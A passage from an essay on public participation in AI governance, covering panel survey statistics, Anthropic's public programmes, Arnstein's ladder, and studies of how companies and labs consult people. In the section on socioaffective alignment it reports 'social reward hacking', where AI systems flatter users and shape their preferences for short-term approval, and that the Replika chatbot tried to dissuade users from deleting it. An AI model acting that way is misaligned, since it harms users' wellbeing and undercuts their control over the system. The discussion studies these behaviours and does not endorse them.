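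A standing panel does this by bringing the same people back for each round. Suppose 1,000 panel members answer a question in March and again in June, and 100 switch from no to yes while 60 switch from yes to no. Support has risen by four points, which would be below the threshold for two separate samples. For a panel with these switches, the threshold is about 2.5 points, because the other 840 people gave the same answer both times and add no noise. The developer can also ask the 160 people who switched what changed their minds.

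Panel members gradually become less like the rest of the public. Two of OpenAI's grant teams found that taking part in a single session made people more likely to think the public could help guide AI. After several sessions, members may have far more confidence in public participation than other people do. Replacing a third of the members each year would limit this effect and still leave enough continuing members to compare responses over time.

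For detecting slow changes in opinion, the total number of people surveyed matters more than how often the developer surveys them. If opinion moves by three points a year, a survey of 1,000 people every three months will rarely detect the change between quarters. Combining each year's four surveys gives 4,000 people and lowers the threshold for detecting a change to 2.2 points, so a comparison of whole years will probably show the shift. The developer can still check the quarterly results for sudden jumps. It should also run a new survey whenever it releases a major update, pupils find a new use for the program, or complaints increase sharply.

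In each round of Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project, which also worked on the model with a public constitution, asks roughly 1,000 people from dozens of countries about AI. Repeating the questions can show large changes in the combined results, but the sample from each country is too small to show much about that country. If a round had 20 people from each of 50 countries, a national shift would need to be about 31 percentage points to be distinguishable from sampling error. By contrast, two waves as large as the first round of Anthropic's Public Record survey could reveal a shift of less than one point among Americans.

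### Anthropic's "hard questions" programme

Asking participants repeatedly is of little use if they never learn what happened to their answers. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Inviting hard questions* asked the public to send in questions about AI's effects on jobs, families, science and society. The company promised to "publicly track and report the specific actions" it was taking, and to be clear about where it might fall short of its goals.

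The launch was also an advertising campaign. Creative Salon lists Claude as the brand, "Hope in Hard Questions" as the campaign and Mother as the creative agency. The campaign's website, Anthropic's *There's hope in hard questions*, has recordings the company collected on a tour of the United States. In one, Kamille, a substitute teacher and tattoo artist, asks whether AI will make diagnosis quicker. She waited six years for a chronic illness to be diagnosed. A campaign like this can collect useful questions, but the company chooses which ones to feature. Kamille's question is more flattering to an AI company than one about who should be liable for its mistakes.

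Anthropic has since announced a fund that is relevant to job loss, the most common fear in the Public Record. In October, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) committed 5% of the company's shares to the fund, subject to stockholders' approval, and the board may add more if the company grows. It gives AI's effect on workers as an example of a problem the fund could address, and mentions $200 million that the company had already committed to that subject. Anthropic has not yet specified what the fund will pay for.

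The same month, Anthropic released its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first in a planned annual series. According to Davis, in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*, the report acknowledges that safeguards can block legitimate researchers and that reviewing their access requests can take days or weeks.

But its chapters follow five goals that Anthropic set for itself, such as making AI safety "a universal practice backstopped by law". The web page that introduces it, Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report*, promises to add to the record over time but does not mention the hard questions programme. Someone who submitted a question in July could find related work in these documents, but could not use the list of chapters to find an action that their question had caused. Anthropic could make this possible by listing the most common questions, how many people asked each one, what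 it did or declined to do in response, and when.

Without such a list, it is hard to tell which actions the company took in response to the public and which it would have taken anyway. Experts quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* raise a similar concern about the company's wider mission, saying it has considerable freedom in how it measures its benefit to society.

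### When AI changes what people want

Repeated consultation relies on people's later answers as a guide to what a system should do, but using the system may have changed those answers. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) point out that alignment research has usually assumed that people's preferences are stable and form independently of the AI system. They argue that a lasting relationship with an AI system can change both what people want and how they judge whether they are getting it, which makes alignment "a non-stationary target".

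Kirk and colleagues are particularly concerned about "social reward hacking", in which an AI system uses social cues to shape people's preferences and perceptions in ways that earn it short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, at the expense of people's long-term wellbeing. This can happen even if neither the developer nor the user intends it. For example, training a model to win users' approval can make it flatter them and agree too readily. They also mention that Replika, a companion chatbot, has tried to dissuade users from deleting it.

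Suppose a survey finds that satisfaction with a companion chatbot has risen from 60% to 70% in a year. The chatbot may have improved, or dissatisfied users may have left. If 600 of 1,000 users were satisfied at first and 143 of the others left, satisfaction among the remaining 857 would be 70% even if nobody's opinion had changed. A third possibility is that users have grown so used to constant agreement that they now expect less from friendship. This is the most troubling explanation, because the developer would have met people's standard partly by lowering it, and another survey of users would seem to confirm its success.

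Interviewing people who left would help test the second explanation. For the third, researchers could randomly give some volunteers access to the chatbot now and others access in six months, then ask both groups what they want from a friend. A difference between the groups would show that using the chatbot had changed people's answers, but not whether the change was bad. A tutoring program that leads a bored pupil to enjoy mathematics also changes her preferences, and few people would want to prevent that.

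Kirk and colleagues accept that legitimate changes are difficult to distinguish from undue influence. One test they mention is whether people would endorse a change if they became aware of it. A researcher could show a man that he now spends two hours a day with the chatbot and sees his friends half as often, and ask whether he is happy with that. He might not endorse his new habits, while the pupil would probably endorse her new interest. But the test isn't conclusive, because the chatbot may also have influenced the values he uses to answer.

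Kirk and colleagues' paper is conceptual, and they say researchers have done surprisingly little empirical work on these effects. Much of the evidence on how people respond to computers comes from single sessions, which can't show what happens over months. The argument is a good reason to keep consulting people who don't use a system, including users' families, even though it doesn't establish that most people's answers are unreliable. These non-users may notice a change that the user does not, and the chatbot has had less opportunity to influence them.

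### Fatigue, pressure groups and unstable rules

Continuing involvement takes people's time. If a fifth of a panel's members drop out after each round, only a third will remain by the sixth, and they will probably be those most interested in AI. Paying people helps, as does asking each person less often. A school could ask a tenth of its parents about the tutoring program each term, rather than asking all of them every time and getting answers from the same few enthusiasts.

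Organised groups can also dominate an open complaints channel. If a campaign persuades 200 members to send the same complaint, the developer may overlook separate complaints from 50 families who have never met. The campaigners may still be right, and they may represent people who have no time to write. The developer should therefore prioritise complaints by how serious the problem is, and use a random sample to estimate how many people share each complaint.

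A small group with strong opinions is not necessarily organised. In every session, the Collective Dialogues team found a few people who strongly opposed restricting what AI assistants may answer, and who disliked the results of majority votes. Another of OpenAI's grant teams, Inclusive.AI, let participants distribute voting tokens among many statements to show how strongly they felt. It found that people considered voting fairer and more democratic when the method took account of strength of feeling and gave everyone an equal say. If everyone gets the same number of tokens, a minority can concentrate its tokens on what matters most to it, but so can the members of a campaign.

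Frequent changes also have drawbacks. Kirk and colleagues cite users of AI companions who reported heartbreak after a company changed its policy on sexual content. A school that planned its homework around three hints would also object if the number of hints changed every month.

A developer can reduce this problem by keeping limits fixed while it revises defaults. For the tutoring program, a limit might be never encouraging a child to keep secrets from her parents, while the number of hints is a default. The developer could revise defaults once a year, with a term's notice, and act sooner only if a rule is causing serious harm. Fixed limits also offer some protection against preferences that AI has shaped, since the developer cannot drop a limit just because users have got used to the behaviour it forbids.

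Before changing a red line, a developer could require stronger evidence and a longer discussion that includes the views of people who don't use the system. It would also need to keep discussing how the limit applies, even when the wording stays the same. For example, if the tutoring program gains a voice and a child begins to confide in it, parents and teachers may disagree about whether a promise to listen without judging encourages her to keep secrets.

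## Who decides after people have been heard

Parents who tell the tutoring company that three hints are too many have been heard once somebody at the company has read their answers. They have a say only if the company can't set the number without them, or if it would face consequences for overruling them. Most of the exercises described so far gave people a hearing and little more. For example, OpenAI's staff decided which of the changes drawn from 1,000 people's rankings went into the Model Spec.

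### Arnstein's ladder

The best-known account of this difference comes from American city planning. In the 1960s, officials promised residents of poor neighbourhoods a part in planning federal programmes such as urban renewal and Model Cities. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities. Her paper *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranked eight kinds of involvement by how much power they gave citizens over the result. The right-hand column applies her ladder to the hospital's X-ray software.

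| Rung | What happens | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Officials use a committee to win support | A patients' committee approves the software after a sales talk |
| 2. Therapy | Officials treat the participants as the problem | Patients who complain about waiting get a class on patience |
| 3. Informing | Information flows one way | A poster explains that software orders the queue |
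| 4. Consultation | Officials ask for opinions but promise nothing | 500 patients fill in a survey |
| 5. Placation | A few citizens get seats but can be outvoted | Two patients join a board of 12 |
| 6. Partnership | Citizens and officials negotiate | The threshold needs the agreement of both the board and the patients |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizens hold most of the seats | Patients hold seven of the 12 seats |
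| 8. Citizen control | Citizens manage the programme | A patients' cooperative runs the department |

Arnstein calls the two lowest rungs "nonparticipation". Informing, consultation and placation are "tokenism", because people can speak but can't make anyone act. Only the top three rungs give citizens power. She concedes that real programmes might need 150 rungs, and that neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc. Because citizens' needs differ, a higher rung isn't always fairer. If most members of the patients' cooperative had chronic illnesses, they could run the department themselves and still neglect the man with the broken rib.

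### When officials listened

One of Arnstein's own examples suggests that consultation can change a plan even when residents are given no power over it. Her claim that "participation without redistribution of power is an empty and frustrating process for the powerless" therefore seems too strong. In Denver, the Model Cities planners assumed that residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. When consulted, the residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and advice, and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare or salary cheque. The two sides agreed to drop the education programme and create credit institutions instead.

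Residents in Providence, Rhode Island, had less success. Their elected representatives, most of whom attended three to five meetings a week, spent an hour discussing where to put six playgrounds for small children. The neighbourhood was half black and half white, but the city proposed four playgrounds for the white district and two for the black one. When black representatives pointed this out, an official replied with a long technical explanation of land costs and available property. Most residents plainly didn't understand it. Federal observers could see that the budget allowed a fairer plan, but the representatives endorsed the city's plan.

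Denver's residents gave the planners information that helped them do what they already wanted. In Providence, the residents wanted a different division of the benefits, and nobody on their side could check the official's figures. The residents could have withheld their endorsement, but that was of little use when they didn't know there was an alternative. Arnstein chose these cases to illustrate her argument, so they can't show how often either outcome occurred.

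In 2020, after the pandemic led to the cancellation of school exams in England, the exams regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to standardise the A-level grades that teachers proposed. Ofqual had consulted the public about its approach in April. In August the model lowered nearly 40% of the grades. Students protested, and within a week the government let them keep their teachers' grades where those were higher. The consultation had not stopped the model from being used, but by August each student could see how it had affected her grades, and ministers had to answer to voters for the result.

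### Four questions about any consultation

These cases suggest some questions to ask before joining a consultation or relying on its results:

- **Who sets the question?** Surveys in poor American neighbourhoods found that mothers' top priority was playgrounds. Arnstein points out that the mothers didn't know free health insurance was a possible option, and might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had.
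- **Who can veto the result?** Participants may have this power themselves, or it may belong to somebody who is independent of the organisation, such as a regulator.
- **Who must answer for ignoring it?** A minister can lose an election. A product manager who ignores a survey may face no consequences at all.
- **Who is paid?** One woman complained to Arnstein's contemporaries that the interviewer earned $3 an hour while her own washing went undone. Some communities demanded a fee.

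A good answer to one question doesn't guarantee a good answer to another. The hospital could pay 500 patients generously for their views on false alarms, but never mention the option of hiring another radiologist and leave the board free to ignore their replies.

### What companies do

*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compares published guidance with commercial practice. It covers 56 documents from 29 organisations, including intergovernmental bodies, governments and campaign groups, but excludes guidance written by companies. It identifies five reasons for involving stakeholders.

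| Aim | Organisations that give it, out of 29 |
|---|---|
| Share power over decisions more evenly | 26 |
| Understand the setting in which people will use the system | 26 |
| Anticipate risks | 22 |
| Increase public understanding and trust | 16 |
| Let outsiders scrutinise and monitor the system | 15 |

Kallina and colleagues then surveyed 130 people who worked on AI systems, and interviewed ten of them. Asked why they involved stakeholders, 58% chose understanding people's needs, 48% chose making the system easier to use and 41% chose meeting customers' expectations. The 28% who chose legal requirements tended to rank them high among their reasons. Only 11% chose giving agency to the people affected, an aim close to the one that 26 of the 29 organisations share.

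Kallina and colleagues conclude that commercial interests are the main motive. The survey answers alone don't establish this, since someone could also want to understand people's needs for ethical reasons. The figures on who took part are better evidence. Of those surveyed, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public. For people affected by a system they don't use, the figures were 32% and 11%. Even if every respondent who involved such people worked on a system that affected them, about two thirds of those systems went ahead without their involvement.

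Timing also limited what people could change. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's purpose with its users or the people it affected, and nearly all said management, or a customer's management, had set it. Most outsiders became involved once there was a prototype to test. At that stage a patient can ask for a clearer screen, but it is too late to suggest a second radiologist.

Even when a team learns about a serious problem, its managers may not act on it. One interviewee had identified significant risks to a vulnerable group and said that management responded only to the prospect of bad press. Eight of the ten interviewees thought that what they learned from stakeholders could conflict with their organisation's commercial interests.

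Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of their survey's 130 participants through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, where they couldn't filter directly for people who work on AI. The participants were mostly men in Britain. The recruitment also mentioned stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted people who cared about it, so ordinary practice may be worse than the survey found.

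### Academic projects and AI laboratories

Researchers have less reason to worry about customers, but they don't seem to share much more power. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) distinguish four modes of participation. Designers can consult people about their preferences, include them in discussing options the designers have already chosen, or collaborate with them to create the options. In the fourth mode, people own the project, which means they also shape the procedure and decide the outcome. Delgado and colleagues don't claim that every project should aim for ownership.

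One study covered 80 papers about AI projects that described themselves as participatory, along with interviews with 12 of the researchers and practitioners behind them. All 80 projects let participants influence the user interface. Only eight let them influence things like the model's features, its objective or the threshold for a decision, and only eight involved them in shaping the system's purpose. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 projects. Just 18 projects involved the same people more than once.

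No project let participants decide against using AI. This is partly because of how Delgado and colleagues selected papers, since a community that rejected an AI system at the first meeting would be unlikely to appear in a paper about designing one. But some teams could not offer that choice. Public-sector interviewees in an earlier version of the study, *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (Delgado, Yang and colleagues, 2021), described laws that required the use of AI tools to assess risk, so people could discuss only how to introduce them.

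The earlier version also describes stand-ins for the people affected. One project asked teachers to imagine that they were children. In another, a participant trained a model of her preferences to vote for her on how to allocate resources. This saves her time, but the model could keep voting indefinitely, even if she changed her mind, and she would have no say in those votes.

There is less evidence from the companies that build the largest models. For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people, nine of whom worked at commercial AI laboratories, between September 2022 and January 2023. Most liked the idea of public participation, but they could more easily list methods they had heard of than describe ones their companies used. When companies did consult outsiders, they usually chose experts. Groves and colleagues found that the people consulted had no power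 over decisions.

The interviewees said that participation was expensive, that nobody was clearly responsible for it, and that some companies feared publishing their methods would help competitors. A discussion about AI models in general had lacked focus and was of little use to the company. One interviewee recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. An interviewee in a later study by Kallina and colleagues reported similar pressure.

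Groves and colleagues did their interviews before Anthropic trained a model on the public's constitution and before OpenAI's collective alignment study. Laboratories probably consult the public more now, but in both cases the company still decided what reached its products.

### Free labour and borrowed approval

Some critics think that weak participation can be worse than none. According to Groves and colleagues, Sloane and colleagues distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice, and warn of "participation washing", in which a company claims to value marginalised people's expertise but uses it as labour, often without acknowledging it. For example, speakers of a rare dialect might spend their evenings correcting a hospital's transcription software. The supplier could then sell the improved version and advertise it as participatory, while giving the speakers no control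 over their recordings.

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that people may help build products that harm their own communities. The dialect recordings, for example, could also make it easier for the police to monitor the speakers' phone calls.

An organisation can also use participation to legitimise a decision it has already made. Arnstein describes a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, where residents asked why they had not helped to write a funding proposal. The officials replied that the meeting was itself an example of participation, and called for a show of hands on items such as a health clinic. Hardly anyone would vote against a clinic, so the vote was weak evidence that residents approved of the plan. One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees saw the same danger at AI companies, which could use the approval of a few Black participants as proof that a product was fair.

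Practitioners often reply that a little participation is better than none. One of Delgado and colleagues' interviewees admitted that "participatory" might mean two hours. Two hours of participation can be enough to find a fault, as the blind pedestrian's question about white canes suggests. But it can't show that pedestrians consent to the robots, and a company that uses it to claim consent makes it harder for the next objector to be heard.

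The simplest remedy for unpaid work is to pay participants, as STELA did, but payment doesn't give them any influence. An organisation can become more accountable by publishing its responses. In *SCOR*, Torkestani and Mansouri (2025) propose regular meetings between companies, regulators and community members, with minutes that give the reason for accepting or rejecting each proposal. They have not tried this. A company could still reject everything, but it would have to give reasons that critics could quote.

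A binding commitment goes further. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, a screenwriters' union, went on strike for nearly five months and won a contract under which studios can't require writers to use AI. The writers could stop production, so the studios had to negotiate with them. Patients can't strike, but the hospital could promise in advance to adopt any threshold a jury chose within a range the hospital's doctors considered safe. The promise would be stronger if someone outside the hospital could enforce it.

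Advocates of community ownership want people to have power before any negotiation starts. *Position* (2025) argues for a "right to AI" and calls for local AI councils, public audits and data that communities manage cooperatively. If the dialect speakers owned their recordings, they could license them to hospitals and refuse the police. Ownership would work less well for a general-purpose model trained on text from much of the internet, since one group's refusal would barely affect the product. Somebody would also have to decide who represents the dialect speakers.

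### The case against democratising AI

All these remedies assume that people affected by AI should have more power over it. In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) makes five objections to the idea that more people should be more involved in more decisions about AI.

He argues that the call for democratisation doesn't answer a real demand for legitimacy. People expect a tax office to justify its power over them, but few expect a vote on the design of a spreadsheet. The objection is convincing for a writing assistant that nobody has to use, but less so for software that helps an agency decide whose benefits to investigate, because claimants can't switch to another agency.

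Himmelreich also considers wider participation redundant because it overlaps with existing ways of governing. The A-level case supports him, because an elected government abandoned the model's results after the consultation had failed to prevent them. But existing institutions can be slow, as the postponement of the AI Act's duties shows. They also represent only people within their borders, so a voter in Kenya who dislikes the rules of an American chatbot has no representative in Congress.

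Participation takes resources, and Himmelreich argues that this leads to injustices of its own. The Dutch city with 18 algorithms on its register could hold a yearly jury for each one. With 18 jurors meeting for four days, that would take

$$18 \times 18 \times 4 = 1{,}296$$

days of residents' time a year, or about six years' work for one person. A retired engineer could spare four days more easily than a single parent with two jobs, so the juries might increase the influence of people who already have plenty. Paying jurors would help, but the money might otherwise have gone to caseworkers who could correct the algorithms' mistakes.

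His fourth objection is that broad participation is morally short-sighted and creates moral problems of its own. When a popular vote neglects a small group, such as the people living beside the polluting factory, the result may be even harder to challenge than a company's decision, because the majority has approved it.

Finally, Himmelreich thinks that participation is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that lead people to demand it. One of Arnstein's examples shows this, although she uses it to criticise sham participation. A father in Pennsylvania took his seriously ill baby to a hospital, where a young doctor told him to take it home and feed it sugar water. The baby died that afternoon. When the father complained to the local community agency, its board invited him to childcare sessions for parents. A seat on a committee would have been more respectful than a childcare class,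 but it still would not have given him the investigation of the hospital that he needed.

Himmelreich would rather make the administrative and executive side of government more democratic. For a welfare-fraud algorithm, that might mean an agency that publishes its error rates, explains its decisions and answers to elected representatives. This would help claimants who have no time for meetings, provided the agency faces consequences for its mistakes.

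Other writers have defended participation. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) describes eight sceptical arguments as misconceptions, but accepts that democratisation may have drawbacks. Tech Policy Press' *The Participatory Turn* argues that claims about cost, complexity and delay often sideline the work needed to give people real power, and that nobody should reorganise public services and workplaces around AI without a legitimate mandate.

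Cost is a reason not to consult everyone about everything, but it is a weaker reason not to consult people about decisions that could seriously harm them. For example, a jury on the welfare-fraud algorithm would be easier to justify than one on the software that schedules the city's bin collections.

### Who should control safety rules

The case for leaving a decision to experts is strongest when a mistake could be catastrophic. Suppose a developer must decide how much a chatbot may reveal about growing a dangerous virus. The answer depends on which steps an amateur would find difficult, and explaining those steps to a jury could spread the knowledge the rule is meant to restrict. A mistake could also kill people who had no connection with the jury. Specialists are better placed to draft such a rule, and a legislature can impose it on every developer, including those that would ignore a consultation.

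Epistocracy is rule by people with superior knowledge. Donahue, in *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy*, accepts that the common objections to it may not apply to AI governance. He still opposes it because it would deny peoples the chance to achieve something morally good together. On this view, a society that works out for itself how AI should treat vulnerable people achieves something it could not achieve by following a committee's instructions, however good. The argument is less persuasive for the virus rule, because few citizens would feel deprived of a moral achievement if virologists chose which laboratory techniques a chatbot may explain.

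Many safety rules, like the hospital's threshold, also involve a moral choice that technical training can't settle. Publix, a German centre for journalism, similarly argues that good collective decisions about AI policy need more than technical expertise, and that companies can present political choices as purely technical ones.

Medicine already combines expert authority with patients' views. Two of Groves and colleagues' interviewees suggested that AI companies could learn from the American approval process for medical devices, which they described as requiring patient involvement. Such a regulator can refuse a product even if its maker's experts are satisfied. This independence matters because a developer's safety staff may know more about its model than anyone else but still depend on its managers for their jobs.

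The same division of authority could apply to the X-ray software. A regulator could set a minimum detection rate for all hospitals and require it for women and men alike, so that no local majority could vote to accept more missed illness in one group. Patients' representatives could then decide how many false alarms to tolerate for a detection rate above that minimum.
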